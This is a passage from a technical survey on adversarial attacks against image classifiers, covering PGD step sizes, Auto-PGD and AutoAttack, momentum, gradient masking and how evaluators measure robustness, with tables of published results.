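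Sign descent on the weights, which corresponds to the ℓ∞ norm, therefore favours solutions whose largest weight is small. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, corresponds to the ℓ1 norm and favours sparse weights. An earlier version of the theorem guaranteed convergence to KKT points only for norms whose square is smooth, which excluded both methods. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same framework to study Adam and Muon, two optimisers used in practice. None of these results establishes whether the solutions are robust. Establishing this would require an argument like the one for S, starting from the new KKT conditions.

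The limit can also be a poor guide to a practical run. Tsilivis and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a pair of MNIST digits with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Earlier theory predicted that Adam would eventually maximise the ℓ2 margin, as gradient descent does. After fitting the training data, Adam first increased the margin that sign descent favours, and switched to increasing the ℓ2 margin only once the loss was below about 10⁻⁷. Accuracy had stopped changing long before then, so a typical run would have ended in the first phase.

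## Step size and misleading gradients in practical attacks

Researchers usually measure an image classifier's resistance to attack by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing this exactly is impractical for a large network, so they run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still labels correctly. This share is never lower than the robust accuracy, and a stronger attack gives a closer estimate.

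Most such tests use the PGD attack with signed steps. For a smooth network, this attack approaches the signed flow within the budget as its steps shrink. In practice a step is often a quarter or a tenth of the budget, so the attack follows the flow only roughly.

### The cost of small steps

Halving the step doubles the number of gradient computations needed to follow the signed flow for a given time, and these add up over a large test set. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing one classifier with up to 1,000 steps per image took about 29 million gradient computations on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

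If the number of steps is fixed instead, an attack with shorter steps can't move the input as far, and it can look weak for that reason alone. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested a small ReLU network that detects intrusions from tables of network traffic data. They ran PGD for ten steps and averaged the network's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations of each feature. The average was 0.776 with steps of 0.005, 0.674 with steps of 0.1, and 0.713 with a single FGSM step. They blame clipping for the weakness of the short steps. But ten steps of 0.005 can change a feature by at most 0.05, so this attack left most of the larger budgets unused. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether following the flow more closely helps.

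Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, came closer to testing that. They ran 1,000-step attacks on adversarially trained classifiers, with step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, so even the smallest steps could cross the permitted range five times. The loss levelled off after a few steps unless the steps were extremely small, and those did not give better final results.

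### Adaptive steps and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein proposed Auto-PGD, an attack that chooses its own step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points, first after 22% of the steps and then at shorter intervals. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved then. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. Each step also carries over a quarter of the previous movement. The early steps are long enough to explore the allowed perturbations before shorter steps climb the loss locally, as gradient flow does.

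They compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on classifiers from published defences, giving each attack 100 steps and five starts per image. The table shows the robust accuracy, in per cent, of six classifiers under some of the attacks. The classifiers were tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, and each is named after the researchers who published the defence. The first four columns of figures are for attacks that use the cross-entropy loss, and the last is for AutoAttack, the larger collection of attacks that contains Auto-PGD.

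| Classifier | PGD, step ε/10 | PGD, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 44.9 | 44.8 | 46.5 | 44.6 | 44.0 |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 62.0 | 61.9 | 63.2 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| Zhang and Wang, 2019 | 67.4 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 62.0 | 36.6 |
| Mustafa and colleagues, 2019 | 17.0 | 13.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Chan and colleagues, 2020 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
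| Atzmon and colleagues, 2019 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 40.2 |

On the first two classifiers, shortening the step from ε/4 to ε/10 made almost no difference. On the next two, the longest fixed step, 2ε, was by far the strongest. A step that long takes every coordinate with a nonzero derivative to one of its limits from any point in the permitted cube, so the attack jumps between the cube's corners and no longer resembles a flow. Croce and Hein compare this attack to an informed random search, and suspect that these defences reshape the loss in a way that defeats ordinary gradient steps. No fixed step suits every network, since 2ε was the weakest choice against the classifier of Chan and colleagues.

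Average robust accuracy across 43 classifiers was 54.8% under the best fixed-step attack (steps of ε/4 with momentum) and 54.0% under Auto-PGD. The adaptive schedule's average gain is small, but the evaluator doesn't have to tune the step size for each network.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, a third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers from recent papers. For all but one, they found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

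### Cycles at the edge of the budget

Doldo and colleagues ran fixed-step PGD for many steps and found that when it fooled an image, it usually did so within the first few. On 12 adversarially trained classifiers, with a step size of ε/4, successful attacks took a median of two or three steps. Half of the successes therefore came before any pixel could have reached its limit.

On the remaining images, the attack often ended in a cycle. Each step depends only on the current point, so once the attack returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same moves indefinitely. The most common cycle alternated between two points on the edge of the budget. In one example, the directions of successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.7, so about 15% of the coordinates reversed direction at each step while the rest were held at their limits. The signed flow would typically bring the reversing coordinates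 to rest where their derivatives are zero. The fixed-step attack instead jumps back and forth across such points, much as gradient descent jumps across a minimum when its step is too large for the curvature.

A shorter step would let the attack settle closer to the resting point, but Doldo and colleagues note that the classifier may still label this point correctly. Stopping the attack as soon as a cycle appeared cut gradient computations by about 90% on four of the five ImageNet classifiers without changing the measured robust accuracy. On some classifiers for smaller images, cycles were rare within 1,000 steps, and the reduction was below 2%.

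Random restarts can also move an attack out of a region where the flow stalls. When Doldo and colleagues restarted the attack from a random point after each cycle, with 500 steps in total per image, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 points on any of seven classifiers. On these networks, few of the attack's failures seem to come from an unlucky starting point.

Doldo and colleagues also say that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD. In their tests, the two were within 1.3 points on three classifiers, and Auto-PGD was 7 to 12 points weaker on the other four. For one of these four, the classifier of Carmon and colleagues, Doldo and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 69.4% under Auto-PGD, but Croce and Hein measured 61.5% with the same loss and the same number of steps and starts. The two papers agree closely on fixed-step PGD for this classifier, so the Auto-PGD figures from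 Doldo and colleagues are doubtful. The safer conclusion is that a well-chosen fixed step can come close to an adaptive schedule on standard adversarially trained networks.

### Momentum and more accurate solvers

A common attack with momentum keeps a weighted sum p of past gradients, each scaled to ℓ1 norm 1, and steps along sign(p). If older gradients lose a fixed share of their weight at every step, their influence vanishes as the steps shrink, and the attack has the same limit as ordinary signed steps. If all past gradients keep their full weight, the limit before clipping is the pair of equations

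x' = sign(p), p' = ∇J(x)/‖∇J(x)‖₁,

where J is the loss. Together they form a second-order system, like the motion of a body under a force. The input keeps moving for a while after the gradient reverses, so it can pass through a place where the signed flow would stop.

Tao and colleagues compared such attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ten steps and a budget of 8/255, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Every method they tried fooled an undefended network on at least 98.7% of the images, so momentum could improve very little. They then tested the same perturbed images on a second network. Iterated FGSM fooled it on 20.6% of the images without momentum and 36.8% with momentum. Momentum therefore made the perturbations more general, which matters to an attacker who can't compute the target network's gradient.

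Another possible improvement is a more accurate differential-equation solver. The attack in *Adversarial Attack Based on Prediction-Correction* uses the improved Euler method. It takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and averages it with the gradient at the starting point. It then returns to the starting point and steps along the sign of the average. With a single step and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the method raised the success rate on an undefended ImageNet classifier from 65.2% to 94.8%. But it used two gradient computations instead of one, and ten ordinary signed steps reached 99.9%. The paper also compares the attacks using equal amounts of computation and finds that the corrected steps generally succeed more often, though it shows this only in graphs. Extra trial steps helped up to about three, then weakened the attack.

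In the same experiments, following the flow more closely made the attack less effective against a different network. Ten short signed steps fooled the network they were computed on far more often than FGSM did, but they fooled a second network slightly less often (24.7% versus 27.2%). The flow depends on details of the first network's gradient that the second may not share.

### One step or many

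Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on FGSM examples makes a network more resistant to FGSM. As Bubeck and colleagues recount, Madry and colleagues showed in 2018 that many-step attacks still fool such networks, and that training on many-step attacks gives better robustness. Bubeck and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this was still hard to explain theoretically.

When the margin is nearly linear, a one-step attack can't need much more budget than a many-step attack. By the earlier bound for signed steps, if the margin's gradient changes by at most a tenth of its ℓ1 norm over the region in question, FGSM needs at most 22% more budget than the best possible attack. So if a one-step attack fails on a network even with a large budget, but a many-step attack succeeds with a small one, the gradient must change a lot near the input.

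Here is a one-dimensional example. Suppose that moving the input by s changes the margin to

1 − 6s(1 − s),

and that the budget is 1. The flow flips the label at s ≈ 0.21, and a single step of 0.25 also succeeds. FGSM uses the whole budget and lands at s = 1, where the margin is back to 1. Training against FGSM alone could produce this shape, because it penalises a high loss only at the end of the full step. The network can lower that loss by moving the decision boundary further away, or by bending the function so that the single step misses.

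Undefended networks can also depart from linearity over a large budget. In the experiments with the improved Euler method, one step of 16/255 failed on about a third of the images whose label ten steps could change. But Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps of 1/255 to fool another undefended ImageNet classifier. Changing the label usually takes much less than the whole budget, so a single step of the right length needs the network to be nearly linear only over that shorter distance.

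### Gradient masking

Some defences make the gradient uninformative without moving the decision boundary farther from the input, which researchers call gradient masking or obfuscation. Gradient flow then stalls or goes the wrong way, even though adversarial inputs lie close by. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner drew attention to the problem in a 2018 paper on the "false sense of security" it creates.

The simplest cause is that small cross-entropy gradients round to zero. This happens in almost every coordinate for Atzmon and colleagues' classifier, so its robust accuracy appears to be 78.9%. Croce and Hein reduced this to about 40% by using PGD to attack the margin instead. Dividing all the scores by a constant before attacking the cross-entropy also gave a much more accurate estimate. AutoAttack avoids the problem by using a loss that divides the gap between the top two scores by the gap between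 the first and third, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the loss.

Gradient masking can hide a complete lack of robustness. One classifier by Pang and colleagues kept 85.7% accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but AutoAttack fooled it on every image.

A discontinuous classifier causes a different failure. Its margin can drop suddenly at a jump, but the gradient on either side does not reflect the drop, so it does not steer a flow towards it. Xiao and colleagues proposed a discontinuous classifier as a defence and reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced this to 40.0%, and Square Attack, which needs no gradient, reduced it to 20.4%. With more queries and restarts, Square Attack reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

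If the classifier is randomised, each computation gives a different gradient, and any one of them may point in a poor direction. Croce and Hein therefore averaged 20 gradients at each point before taking a step, a technique they credit to Athalye and colleagues. For one randomised defence, AutoAttack with this averaging lowered the reported robust accuracy from 52.8% to 26.3%.

A differential-equation solver can cause gradient masking when it is part of the classifier. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) studies networks that compute their output by solving such an equation. Robust accuracy under PGD was 0% with solvers that use a fixed step. With a solver that adapts its step to the input, the network appeared partly robust even after 1,000 attack steps. The paper attributes this apparent robustness to masking by the solver.

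### How evaluators check for masking

A common check on an attack is to add steps and restarts. If robust accuracy keeps falling, the original attack was too weak. *MemLoss* (2025) reports only a slight fall for its CIFAR-10 classifier and concludes that the gradients are not masked. The classifier of Atzmon and colleagues is a counterexample to that reasoning, since three very different step sizes, with and without momentum, all gave the same wrong figure of 78.9%. The result can be stable because the attack has already found every adversarial example there is, or because it cannot move from its starting point.

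Changing the kind of attack is more informative. Evaluators try several losses, including ones that don't depend on the scale of the scores, and compare gradient attacks with gradient-free search. An attacker who knows the gradient should normally do at least as well as one who doesn't, so a clear win for random search is a warning sign that the gradients may be misleading. AutoAttack automates much of this, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still used it to evaluate a new defence in September 2026. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. A longer search can still find more adversarial perturbations, as the 8.0% result for the discontinuous classifier shows.

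### What the path of an attack reveals

Evaluators could also look at the attack's path, such as how smoothly the loss rises or how steady the gradient's direction is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested whether such measurements indicate robustness. The study used a small network with two convolutional layers and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing. Durgule trained one version of the network normally and two against PGD attacks, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule then recorded a 20-step attack on each version, from one random start, using 3,000 images that the network had classified correctly.

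| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, budget 0.1 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Against a budget of 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Against a budget of 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Because their robust accuracy differed by 60 points, Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably measure robustness. However, the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, at which the two networks are about equally robust, so one would expect similar curves.

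Durgule measured the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive points of the attack. Early in the attack, it averaged 0.758 for the network trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained with 0.2. The second network's gradient direction was less steady, yet the network was about as robust as the first at the smaller budget and far more robust at the larger one. This fits the theory of gradient flow, in which a steady gradient direction makes the path straight but does not determine how far it must go.

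Durgule found that the networks differed most clearly in the number of steps before the label changed. This measure is close to robust accuracy, since the images counted as robust are those whose labels stay the same through all 20 steps. The study covers one dataset and one small architecture, and Durgule cautions against treating its results as universal.
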